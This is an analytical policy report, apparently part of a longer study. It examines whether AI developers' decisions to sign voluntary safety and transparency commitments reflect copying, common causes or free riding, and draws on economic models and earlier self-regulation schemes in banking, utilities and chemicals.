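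### Meta's opposite choice on the marking code

In July 2026, Meta signed the EU code on marking AI-generated content. In the company's announcement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) connected the decision to labelling that Meta had begun planning in February 2024. He also mentioned its work with other companies on technical standards, and warned against confusing people with too many labels and adding to providers' regulatory burden.

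The two codes offer similar legal benefits. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, signatories can use the marking code to demonstrate compliance, while non-signatories may need a gap analysis and may receive more requests for information. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same maximum fine for breaking the marking rules as for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

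Both codes also attracted plenty of signatories, including several of Meta's closest rivals. Since the convener, the benefits and many of the peers were the same, the content of the codes probably mattered to Meta. One involved extending work it was already doing, and the other contained rules it considered excessive.

Other companies also treated the two codes differently, as the latest lists show.

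| Company | General-purpose AI code (September 2026) | Marking code (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Not listed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not listed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed |

A uniform tendency to join longer lists cannot explain this pattern. A defender of the bandwagon view would have to add that the number of signatories a company needs to see before joining depends on what the commitment requires.

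Timing might also explain Meta's change. In 2025 the Commission could not fine it for another year, whereas the marking duties took effect within days of its signature in 2026. But if approaching enforcement had been decisive, Meta should also have signed the general-purpose code by September 2026, and it had not.

The difference could also come from who enforces the rules. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities judge whether a company's marking measures are adequate. Meta operates across the EU, so one method that every authority recognises could save it a good deal of work. If so, the marking code offered the larger legal benefit, even though the Commission describes the benefits of the two codes in almost the same words.

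The bandwagon view cannot be ruled out either. *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, reported that Meta confirmed its decision a few days after Google. Meta may have followed Google, or may have wanted to avoid being conspicuously absent for a second year. However, the Commission had set a deadline of 27 July for companies that wanted to appear on the opening list, and both companies may simply have been working toward that date.

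### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski explained in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) why such cases are so hard to settle. He compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell from the movements alone whether the image caused the person's movements or reflected them. Similarly, a company's behavior is part of its group's behavior, so a match between the two does not show that the group influenced the company.

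The Chinese developers' absence from the EU code illustrates the difficulty, because three different explanations would all produce a list with no Chinese names. The developers may be copying one another, with each waiting for a Chinese rival to sign first. They may be responding to a common cause, such as Chinese export rules. Or they may have made the same choice without any shared pressure, because they are similar companies with similar products and similar reasons to avoid the paperwork.

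A simplified version of Manski's model shows why counting signatures does not help. Let *m* be the share of companies in a group that sign and *k* the share that would sign if every company ignored the others. Let *β* be the strength of the peer effect, meaning how much a larger share of signatories raises each company's likelihood of signing. Then

*m* = *k* + *βm*, which gives *m* = *k* / (1 − *β*).

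Suppose 80% of the group signs. If companies ignore one another, *β* is 0 and *k* must be 80%. But a *β* of 0.5 with a *k* of 40% gives the same result, as does a *β* of 0.75 with a *k* of 20%. An observer who knows only that 80% signed cannot tell which pair of values is correct.

The difference matters to a convener deciding where to direct its effort. Suppose officials offer a small legal benefit that raises *k* by five percentage points. With no peer effect, the share of signatories rises from 80% to 85%. With a *β* of 0.5 it rises to 90%, and with a *β* of 0.75 it rises to 100%.

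The order in which companies sign can also be misleading. Suppose a government publishes a code on 1 June, and the law behind it takes effect on 1 September. Two companies, Alder and Birch, both decide to sign before then if their lawyers find no serious problem. Alder's lawyers finish their review on 30 June. Birch's are busy with a merger and finish on 31 July. Each company signs the day its review ends.

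Birch signed a month after Alder, but it would have signed on 31 July even if Alder had refused, because the deadline caused both signatures. If Birch had instead planned to stay out and changed its mind when it saw Alder's name, the published dates could be the same. Google and Meta made their announcements on the marking code a few days apart, just before a cut-off, and an outsider likewise cannot tell from the timing whether one company's decision influenced the other's.

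### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A researcher could test for a peer effect by finding an event that affected only some of a company's peers. Suppose Japan gave tax relief to companies that signed a certain code, and Japanese companies signed it. French developers would get nothing from the tax relief, but some compete mainly with Japanese companies and others with Brazilian ones. If those with Japanese rivals then signed more often than similar developers with Brazilian rivals, that would suggest a peer effect. The comparison would need many developers, and it would fail if the tax relief also let Japanese companies cut their prices, since the French developers might then be responding to the prices. Economists have used similar comparisons in other industries.

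A convener could also run an experiment by inviting every eligible company to sign but including the current list of signatories in only half of the letters, chosen at random. Legal deadlines and news would affect both halves equally, so a clear difference in signatures would be evidence that the list mattered. Companies that weren't sent the list could still look it up because it is public, which would make its effect seem smaller than it is.

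Such an experiment would work poorly for frontier developers because there are so few of them. If each half had ten companies, a difference of seven signatures to five could easily be due to chance, whereas 140 to 100 would be very unlikely to be chance if each half had 200. The marking code is open to a wide range of organisations, so it would be a more practical place to try the experiment than a commitment for a few laboratories.

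Internal records could help explain the decisions of the small group of firms that an experiment cannot cover. Copying would be an unlikely explanation if a company's lawyers recommended signing and its executives agreed before any rival had announced a decision, but a likely one if the executives waited to learn what Google would do. Companies rarely publish such records, though, and executives may write down a legal reason for a decision they made because they feared being the only company not to sign.

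### How both explanations could be true

A defender of the bandwagon view can reply that a company's own reasons for signing may grow stronger as others sign. Suppose there are 40 developers, and the AI Office can carry out 20 detailed reviews a year, all of them on developers that have not signed. If ten have signed, the other 30 each have a two-in-three chance of a review. If 30 have signed, the remaining ten can each expect two reviews a year. A company might then sign only to avoid a review, without caring what its rivals think, and still be responding to their signatures.

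Customers could have a similar effect. A buyer that insists on a signature has little choice of supplier when few developers have signed, but once most have, it can easily add the requirement to its standard contract, and the remaining developers lose business by staying out. Developers also have a technical reason to join commitments on marking AI-generated pictures, because a shared labelling method becomes more useful as more companies adopt it.

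In both cases there is a bandwagon effect, even though each company is acting on its own legal or commercial interests. In Manski's terms, *k* would rise with *m* instead of staying fixed, and it would be even harder to tell from the list how much companies influence one another directly.

Whether this happens with the EU code is unknown. The Commission says that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information, but it does not say that requests will increase as the list grows. Because it has not named the companies it questioned in August 2026, outsiders cannot check whether it is asking more of non-signatories than of signatories. If pressure rises with the number of signatories, it should also ease when that number falls, and the general-purpose list is shorter now than when the Commission first published it in August 2025.

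## The case that a longer list weakens the reason to join

A growing list could make it more profitable to stay out, even if each new signature also made staying out less comfortable by leaving the AI Office with fewer outsiders to question. When signatories spend longer on testing and hold some models back, a company that has promised nothing can sell to their waiting customers. If the commitments persuade lawmakers that legislation is unnecessary, that company avoids legal requirements too. It therefore has a reason to free ride, welcoming a long list while staying off it.

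A long list may also be weaker evidence about each company on it. If almost any organisation can sign, customers and officials learn little from seeing a company's name there, so the company gains less by signing.

### Free riding among six developers

The economist Scott Barrett analysed free riding among countries in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force a country to cut its pollution, so an agreement lasts only if its members do better by staying than by leaving. AI developers considering a voluntary commitment are in a similar position.

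Suppose there are six developers. Each signature makes the industry safer, which is worth 1 to every developer, including the one that signs. Not counting that benefit, a signatory loses 2.5 by keeping its promise.

| Number of signatories | Result for each signatory | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
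| 6 | 3.5 | – |

Nobody signs alone, because a single signatory loses 1.5. If three developers sign together, they gain 0.5 each, while the three outsiders gain 3 each without taking on any obligations. An outsider that also signed would see its gain fall from 3 to 1.5, so all three stay out. All six would be better off if everyone signed, gaining 3.5 each, but no outsider can bring that about alone.

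In Barrett's theory, signatories choose as a group and keep the promise only while the group gains from it. This gives each of three signatories a reason to stay. If one left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by keeping the promise, so they would give it up, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. With four signatories, one can leave and get 3 instead of 1.5, because the other three still gain from the promise and will keep it.

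A developer has the strongest reason to sign a commitment that would collapse without its participation. On a longer list, no single developer is needed, so each can stay out without putting the others' restraint at risk.

With 60 developers, the same numbers still give only three signatories and leave 57 outsiders. Making each signature more valuable shortens the list. If a signature were worth 2 to everyone, two signatories would already gain 1.5 each, and a third developer would get 4 by staying out but 3.5 by joining. The list would stop at two, even though six signatures would bring each developer 9.5. Barrett similarly concluded that many countries will sign a treaty when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway, but few will sign when it would add a lot.

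### Adding a cost for staying out

Now suppose that customers and officials think a little worse of the outsiders each time a company signs, so that an outsider loses 0.6 for every name on the list. With three signatories, an outsider gets 3 − 1.8, or 1.2. It would get 1.5 by joining, so the fourth developer signs. The fifth would get 1.6 by staying out and 2.5 by signing, and the sixth would get 2 by staying out and 3.5 by signing, so both sign and gain more by it than the fourth did. A developer that left the full list would fall from 3.5 to 2, so the full list is stable.

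Recruiting the first signatories is still difficult because a developer that sees two names gets 0.8 by staying out and 0.5 by joining. The first three must therefore act together unless a clause in the commitment makes their promises depend on one another.

A short formula shows why the two versions end so differently. Let *n* be the number of companies already on the list and *r* the reputational cost of each name to an outsider. A company that joins gets *n* + 1 − 2.5, and one that stays out gets *n* − *rn*. The gain from joining is the difference:

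*rn* − 1.5

A company loses 1.5 by joining when *r* is 0, however many others have signed. When *r* is 0.6, joining leaves it better off once the list has three names.

In the version without reputation, then, a longer list leaves the price of joining unchanged. For the count itself to deter companies, staying out must become more profitable with every signature, for example because some customers leave each company that holds its models back. Let *s* be the value of that extra business to an outsider for each signatory. The gain from joining becomes:

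(*r* − *s*)*n* − 1.5

With *r* fixed at 0.6, if *s* is 0.2, the list needs four names before another developer joins. If *s* is 0.4, it needs eight, which is more than the number of developers. If *s* is 0.7, each new name makes joining less attractive.

Whether a longer list attracts or deters other developers depends on which grows faster as companies sign, the embarrassment of staying out or the business a company can win by staying out. Nobody has measured either for AI developers, and either may grow unevenly. Outsiders may feel almost no embarrassment until most comparable companies have signed. But the last developer not bound by the commitments may also have the most to gain, because it could have part of the market to itself.

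### How well the example fits AI commitments

The example fits the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks the company cannot keep within its own limit. Suppose several signatories held back models too good at breaking into computer networks. A developer that had not signed could release a similar model, win customers who wanted the most capable system, and still benefit from the signatories' caution.

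Signatories of the EU's general-purpose AI code discussed this kind of competitor with the AI Office on 17 July 2026, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, from the digital policy project CADE. The meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which apply when a company considers making its own models more capable because a competitor is deploying systems that may be unsafe. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

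A marginal-risk clause reduces the gain from free riding. In the six-developer example, the fourth company stays out because it expects the other three to keep restraining themselves. It gains less by staying out if they would drop their limits in response. But the clause also makes the promise less reliable, because there may always be a competitor whose behavior could justify using it.

Other commitments leave less room for free riding. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws keeps much of the benefit, because its own product becomes safer. In the EU, a developer that refuses to sign must still meet its legal duties under the AI Act.

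Some American states have also imposed duties on companies whether or not they sign. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian law, in force since 1 January 2026, that requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law. A company covered by these laws must write a framework even if it stays off the Seoul list, although it may still avoid the more demanding promise to withhold a model.

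Free riding would be hard to detect, because a company that stayed out to profit from its rivals' caution would be unlikely to say so. DeepSeek looks like a possible case because it builds capable models and signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU codes, but Zhang and colleagues report that it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The companies promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. Five more Chinese companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

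A company determined to avoid all restraint would also have stayed off the Chinese list if it could. DeepSeek may have found a state-backed body at home harder to refuse than the British and South Korean governments. Its absence from the Seoul list may therefore have more to do with who asked than with a plan to exploit the signatories.

### When almost anyone can sign

The six-developer example assumes that companies keep their promises and that customers believe them. If customers doubt those promises, staying out does less damage to a developer's reputation. Suppose the damage drops from 0.6 to 0.4 for each name on the list. With three signatories, a fourth developer gets 1.8 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so the list stops at three again.

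The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why a credential can lose its value in this way. An employer can learn about a job applicant's ability from a degree only if less able people find degrees harder to earn. Likewise, a customer can learn about a developer's caution from a signature only if careless developers are less willing to sign.

Suppose again that half of an industry's developers are careful and half are careless, and that 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones have signed. A signatory then has a 75% chance of being careful, compared with about 13% for a non-signatory. If signing becomes easier and 80% of the careless developers sign, the list grows from 60% of the industry to 85%, but the chances become 53% for a signatory and 33% for a non-signatory. Knowing whether a company has signed is then much less useful to a customer trying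 to judge whether it is careful.

As the list grows, a careful company has less reason to sign, because its signature no longer distinguishes it from most of its competitors. A careless company can still benefit a little from the careful companies' reputation by signing, with almost no effort. A list that is easy to join can therefore keep growing while each signature loses value. However, voluntary schemes in chemicals and banking have suffered from members leaving in large numbers as well as from weak performers joining.

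The EU codes are deliberately open to many kinds of organisation. According to the European Commission, a "potential future provider" of a general-purpose model can sign the general-purpose code, so an organisation can join before it has a model the code would apply to. The marking code's signatories include the airline Lufthansa, and the Commission regards the large share of small companies on that list as a sign that the code helps businesses of every size comply with the law. Broad entry is an advantage for that purpose and becomes a problem only if someone treats the number of signatories as a measure of caution.

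Customers who read the names can avoid part of the problem. A bank choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI is unlikely to think less of either because an airline has signed the same code. A careless signatory does more damage if it competes directly with the careful ones.

There is some evidence of such differences among frontier developers. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, and so had Anthropic, which received the highest grade. A customer could not have told from the signature alone whether a developer was near the top or the bottom of the index. The grades depend on the judgement of the institute's reviewers, and they cover more than the promises made in Seoul.

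### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of early and late signatories. They turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on what each had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

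| When the companies signed | Companies | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 15.6 points |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 6.4 points |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% | – |

The signatories on the July list scored 69% on average. Adding the September group lowers the average to 56%, and adding Apple lowers it to 53%. All the scores describe the end of 2024, so the drop comes entirely from adding companies with weaker records.

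Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group did better because its companies' business practices fit the commitments better. The July group also had more time to publish documents, but the researchers thought this a less likely explanation because both groups had more than 15 months. Apple had only five months, which makes its score harder to compare.

The scores differ even more clearly by type of company. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and none of the other ten companies scored above 60%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, lower than several companies that signed in September. The gap between the July and September groups may therefore be due more to the type of company that joined than to joining late.

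A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. The researchers gave a zero whenever they could not find adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but some of them may protect the weights well and keep the details private for security reasons.

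The method can also make companies look better than they are. Fourteen received full credit for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, in many cases because they had no models that produced either. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. The researchers found evidence for only seven companies that information about risks was being shared in such a forum.

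The study's largest gap for the argument about easy entry is that it scored only companies that had signed. Customers could still learn a good deal from a signature in the September group if similar non-signatories would have scored 10%, but nothing if they would have scored 45%. The researchers also did not score the signatories' conduct before they signed, so the results cannot show whether signing changed what any company did.

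### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories.

METR's December 2025 record shows six signatories without a framework. The count rises to eight if partial documents are excluded, because IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI running on devices. An earlier version of the record showed 11 companies with frameworks and listed Nvidia among those without one, so Nvidia accounts for the whole increase to 12.

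The most recent reliable figure is 12 of the 20 signatories, from December 2025. No complete count from 2026 has been found. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still put the number of such policies at 12 in June 2026, which suggests little change, but that figure may be older than the rest of the page.

These numbers do not show that companies became less reliable as the Seoul list grew. Ten of the original 16 signatories published a framework, as did Magic and Nvidia, two of the four companies that joined in February 2025. With so few companies, the difference is too small to mean much. Six of the eight companies without a full framework were original signatories, so the problem began before the list grew.

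Publishing a framework did not always require much new work. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 2026. The Seoul text let companies choose their own limits, so a signatory can revise its promises without signing anything new.

It can be hard to hold a company to the frameworks that do exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 documents with risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found many parts missing or underspecified, and commitments so vague that an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had kept them. It added that low scores may be natural in such a young field. In a November 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute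 judged from companies' own survey answers that some had substantially implemented their frameworks, but it could not establish how far others had.

Weak compliance supports the argument about easy entry but undercuts the one about free riding. An outsider can profit from other companies' restraint only if those companies hold back. If signatories keep releasing the same models at the same speed, staying off the list brings no commercial advantage, and a company might as well sign. Free riding should therefore be the greater danger when commitments are strict and companies keep them, and loss of meaning when commitments are loose.

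### The shorter EU list

The signatory list for the general-purpose AI code grew slightly from its original 26 names, then shrank. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 27 signatories as of December 2025, and the European Commission listed 28 full signatories on 17 April 2026. The number on the Commission's page had fallen to 21 by 1 August and was unchanged on 9 September.

Eight small organisations disappeared from the list between April and August: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One new name, AI Studio Delta, appeared. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI remained.

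No explanation from the European Commission or any of the eight organisations has been found, and a missing name does not prove that an organisation withdrew. The Commission publishes names only with the signatories' agreement, so an organisation could ask officials to remove its name and still adhere to the code. Officials may also have decided that some of the eight did not provide general-purpose models and were unlikely to do so.

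The eight names had gone before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 2 August 2026. This timing does not settle why they went, because a small organisation might have wanted to leave before enforcement began, or officials might have wanted an accurate list by then.

Free riding is unlikely to explain the change, because none of the eight was an obvious competitor to the large laboratories whose restraint it would have exploited. The change has more to do with how easy it was to join. If the eight had no general-purpose models, the list of 21 shows more accurately than the list of 28 which companies have accepted the code for models they provide.

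A developer that had stayed away because the code admitted almost anyone should then find the shorter list more attractive. Neither Meta nor any large Chinese developer had joined by 9 September, but they had had at most a few months to respond to the change.

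## Whether firms copied one another in other industries

Companies in other industries signed voluntary commitments long before AI developers did, and researchers have followed some of these commitments long enough to see which companies joined, when, and how they behaved afterwards. None of these studies measures the effect of a published signatory count. The study that best separates copying from a common cause does not involve a signatory list, but it is the best place to start because it shows what good evidence of copying looks like.

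### A test based on close shareholder votes

Shareholders of American companies can propose measures for a vote at the annual meeting, for example that the company publish its greenhouse gas emissions. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019), in *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, used these votes to test whether companies follow their rivals in adopting voluntary measures on matters such as the environment and working conditions. Observing that rivals often adopt such measures at about the same time is not enough to show this, because of the reflection problem.

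The method, regression discontinuity, compares companies where shareholder proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Suppose 51% of the votes at one oil company favour an emissions report, and 49% do at another. A few investors could have changed either result, so the two companies are probably alike in most other ways, including how much their shareholders care about the climate. But only the first is now under pressure to publish a report.

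The next step is to compare the two companies' rivals. Suppose that within a year 28% of the first company's rivals start publishing their emissions, compared with 20% of the second company's. A new law or a change in public opinion could explain the 20%, but not easily the extra eight percentage points, because it would affect both groups, which differ mainly in whether a competitor's proposal passed.

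One pair of companies would prove little, and very close votes are rare, so researchers combine many votes, including some further from 50%. They then estimate how rivals' behavior changes as support for a proposal rises. If shared attitudes were the only cause, the number of measures rivals adopt would rise gradually with support. A sudden jump at 50% suggests that the proposal's passing led rivals to adopt more measures.

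*Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* reports such a jump. After a proposal narrowly passed and the company carried it out, competitors adopted similar practices. In a 2016 version of the paper, Cao and colleagues found that competitors also had higher social responsibility scores the following year. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as banks or investors spreading the practices between companies.

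They also found that share prices fell around the time of the vote for the competitors that would have had the most difficulty catching up. This suggests that investors expected the new practices to give the first company an advantage. Sim (2018), writing for Singapore Management University, explained that one company's programme can be a competitive threat to others. The competitors seem to have copied the first company's programme to protect their business.

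This is good evidence that one company's decision can cause another's, but the commercial motive limits how far it applies to AI. Competition might lead a developer to match a rival's promise to label AI-generated pictures if customers want labels. But it could discourage the developer from matching a rival's promise to withhold a dangerous model, because the developer may gain more by releasing its own.

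The method also depends on chance deciding the close votes. Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger found in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019) that management wins them more often than would be expected by chance, perhaps because executives lobby large investors when they expect a close result. Companies where a proposal narrowly passed may therefore have weaker managers than those where it narrowly failed. Activists who win at one company may also take the same proposal to its rivals, which could then seem to be copying the first company when they are giving in to the activists.

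The study would be hard to repeat with frontier developers because there are few of them, and some have owners who can decide any shareholder vote. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a proposal he opposes cannot narrowly pass. The companies in the study also acted without a convener collecting signatures, so the results cannot show whether a tenth signatory has more influence than a second.

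### Banks that lent to the same projects

The Equator Principles are closer to an AI commitment because they have a public list of adopters and require some restraint. They are voluntary rules for banks that finance large projects such as dams and pipelines. A bank that adopts them promises to assess the environmental and social damage a project may cause, and to refuse the loan if the borrower will not or cannot comply with them. The first banks adopted them in June 2003, after years of public campaigns against their lending.

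The Equator Principles grew from 10 founding members to 83 members by December 2015, according to UNEP Inquiry/CIGI's *The Equator Principles*. Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, put the total at 92 at the beginning of 2018. They studied 761 banks that arranged project loans between 2003 and 2014, 60 of which had adopted the principles by the end of that period.

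| Period | New adopters in the study | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 14 |
| 2004–2009 | 33 | 5.5 |
| 2010–2014 | 13 | 2.6 |

Adoption slowed by half after 2009, and the researchers concluded that the principles had not gained momentum. If each new signatory had made the next bank more likely to join, adoption should have sped up, since about 700 banks had not yet joined. But the slowdown does not rule out a peer effect, because the first adopters already dominated project lending, and many of the remaining banks may have had little reason to join whatever their peers did.

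#### Pressure from a lending partner

Several banks usually arrange a large project loan together, so Contreras and colleagues could see which banks worked together. If an adopter shares a loan with a bank that has not adopted the principles, the adopter has to do the extra environmental review itself. This gives it a practical reason to press a non-adopter it often works with to join.

The researchers measured this pressure as the share of an adopter's loans over the previous five years that it had arranged with a particular bank. They then estimated how the bank's chance of adopting the principles each year depended on the previous year's share, allowing for the bank's region, its market share and the size of the market.

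Banks under strong pressure, with about 17% of their partners' loans arranged with them, were roughly a third more likely to adopt than banks for which the figure was 1%. Simply working with an adopter made little difference, and the 14 original adopters did not exert noticeably more pressure on their partners than later ones did. Banks seem to have responded to partners that relied on them, whether or not those partners were famous early signatories.

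The study also gives adoption rates after 12 years of 55% under strong pressure and 40% under weak pressure. These rates are sums of the model's yearly chances of adoption, and they give more weight to banks with more partners, because the data include a bank once for every partner it had in a year. They cannot be shares of actual banks, since only 60 of the 761, or about 8%, adopted the principles. The difference between the 55% and 40% rates is more informative than either rate.

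#### Copying without signing

Banks that themselves relied heavily on adopters were slower to join. On the same scale, their adoption rate was about 30%, compared with 65% for banks that relied on adopters very little. The researchers suggest that these banks learned to carry out environmental reviews by working with adopters, which kept them attractive as partners. Staying off the list also let them finance projects that adopters had to refuse.

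If this explanation is right, the banks copied the practice without signing the commitment, so counting signatories would not reveal their change in behavior. AI developers could likewise adopt a rival's tests without making its promise to withhold unsafe models. A convener that saw no new signatories would then underestimate the influence of the existing ones.

#### Public campaigns and the study's limits

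Outside pressure mattered too. BankTrack, an organisation that monitors banks' lending, publishes a list of projects it considers harmful. A bank with an average market share was 67% more likely to adopt the principles in the year after financing a listed project. The effect was smaller for banks with larger market shares, perhaps because they already had strong reputations and more business to lose.

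Both results are weaker in a sample about half the size, for which data on banks' profits and assets were available. The effect of controversial projects was statistically significant in only one of nine versions of the analysis. The effect of pressure from partners remained in eight of the nine, but was about half as strong.

The study's main weakness is that banks choose their partners. Banks with similar attitudes to environmental risk may prefer to work together and may also adopt the principles for similar reasons. Looking at partnerships from earlier years does not solve this problem, because the shared attitudes may predate those partnerships. No event such as a close vote led one bank to adopt the principles while a similar bank stayed out.

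#### How far project lending resembles frontier AI

Frontier developers rarely depend on one another as these banks did. The nearest equivalent may be a cloud company that has signed a commitment and rents computing power to a developer that has not. The cloud company could make signing a condition of the contract, but would risk losing the customer to another provider.

Compliance was also cheap for most banks. Contreras and colleagues cite an earlier finding that hiring experts and reviewing a project cost a tiny fraction of the fee a bank earned for advising on it. A frontier developer that withheld its best model could lose far more. If adoption was slow among banks that faced such small costs, attracting reluctant companies to a list of strict AI commitments could be even harder.

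Outsiders can only partly check compliance in both banking and AI. Banks that adopt the principles publish annual reports on how they apply them, much as Seoul signatories are supposed to publish safety frameworks, but outsiders cannot easily see which loans a bank refused.

Project lending shares with AI development the danger that an outsider will take business a more cautious company has turned down. When the World Bank withdrew from financing the Three Gorges Dam in China because of the threat to wildlife, large private banks stepped in. The public criticized them heavily, which added to the pressure that led banks to develop the principles.

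### Utilities that joined after the launch

In 1994 the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry's trade associations agreed on a voluntary programme called Climate Challenge. Each utility that joined set its own target for limiting greenhouse gases by 2000 and reported its progress every year. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time. The industry hoped to avoid regulation, and the department said that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation".

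The programme began with a long list of signatories and attracted few more. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) reports that utilities signed 124 agreements in all, some of them covering several companies. Utilities had signed 106 of these by the official ceremony in March 1995, which Vice President Al Gore attended in support, and they signed only 18 more over the next four years or so.

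Of the 132 large utilities in the study, 62 joined at the ceremony, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The opening list could have influenced only the 70 that did not join at the ceremony, and 30% of those joined later.

#### Who joined early and who joined late

A simple comparison of members' and non-members' emissions could be misleading, because a utility that already planned to cut its emissions might also be keener to join. Delmas and Montes-Sancho therefore first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or never, given its circumstances. They then examined whether those likelihoods helped to explain how much carbon dioxide each utility emitted per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

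Early joiners were under more political pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the main trade association and to be among the largest sellers in their state. Late joiners faced no more political pressure than the utilities that stayed out, and they had spent less on controlling air pollution than either of the other groups.

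Only the early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than non-members did. Members as a whole showed no significant difference from non-members. The size of the early joiners' improvement is unclear. The article gives it as 14.1%, but in its worked example emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a drop of about 70%.

The early White House signatories also outscored the later ones, perhaps because the promises suited their businesses better. That explanation fits the utilities less well, because all 132 produced electricity and the promise to limit greenhouse gases applied to most of them.

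#### Two possible effects of the early list

There is some evidence that staying out hurt a utility's reputation. Nine months after the ceremony, an American nonprofit named Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined Climate Challenge.

The early list may also have led later members to make less effort. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had promised cuts equal to almost half of those the United States had pledged at the 1992 Earth Summit. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that companies joining after the announcement may have thought the programme would succeed without them. A utility could then sign to avoid criticism and leave the reductions to others.

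On this account, a growing list attracts companies but also weakens their reasons to keep their promises, so a bandwagon effect and free riding could occur together. Conveners who only count signatories would notice the bandwagon effect but not the free riding.

But the researchers did not test whether the number of earlier members influenced later ones. A late joiner may have seen the other names and wanted to be associated with them, or it may have needed longer to agree on its targets. With only 21 late joiners, the estimate of their emissions is also too imprecise to rule out some improvement.

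#### How far the utilities resemble frontier developers

The two industries differ most in how easily outsiders can check a promise. Federal agencies collected data on the utilities' emissions and electricity production, so the researchers could compare companies using a single measure. No equivalent measure exists for the danger posed by an AI model. An AI company that signs without changing anything should therefore be harder to detect than a utility that did the same.

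Utilities also faced less competition than AI developers do. Most American households in the 1990s had to buy electricity from the local company, so a utility that spent money on cleaner power would not immediately lose them to a rival. An AI developer that spends an extra three months on testing can lose customers in that time. Utilities that joined late apparently did little even without this pressure, which suggests that weak compliance could be a greater problem among AI developers.

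### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The American chemical industry introduced its Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and attributes it to the industry's poor public image. The industry's main trade association required its members to take part.

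The signatures are weak evidence of whether companies copied one another. A chemical company may have accepted Responsible Care mainly to remain a member of an association that lobbied for it. It could also stay out and still benefit from much of that lobbying, as Nash points out in a study of trade associations' environmental codes. She found that such codes appeared in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy, which suggests that companies were responding to the same distrust.

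In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined which companies joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care program and what they did next. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government. Members tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than comparable companies. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members.

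The dirtier chemical companies joined, whereas the early members of Climate Challenge had invested more than others in controlling pollution. A commitment can help a company with a bad record repair its reputation or one with a good record get credit for work it has already done, so a signature alone does not show which kind of record a company has.

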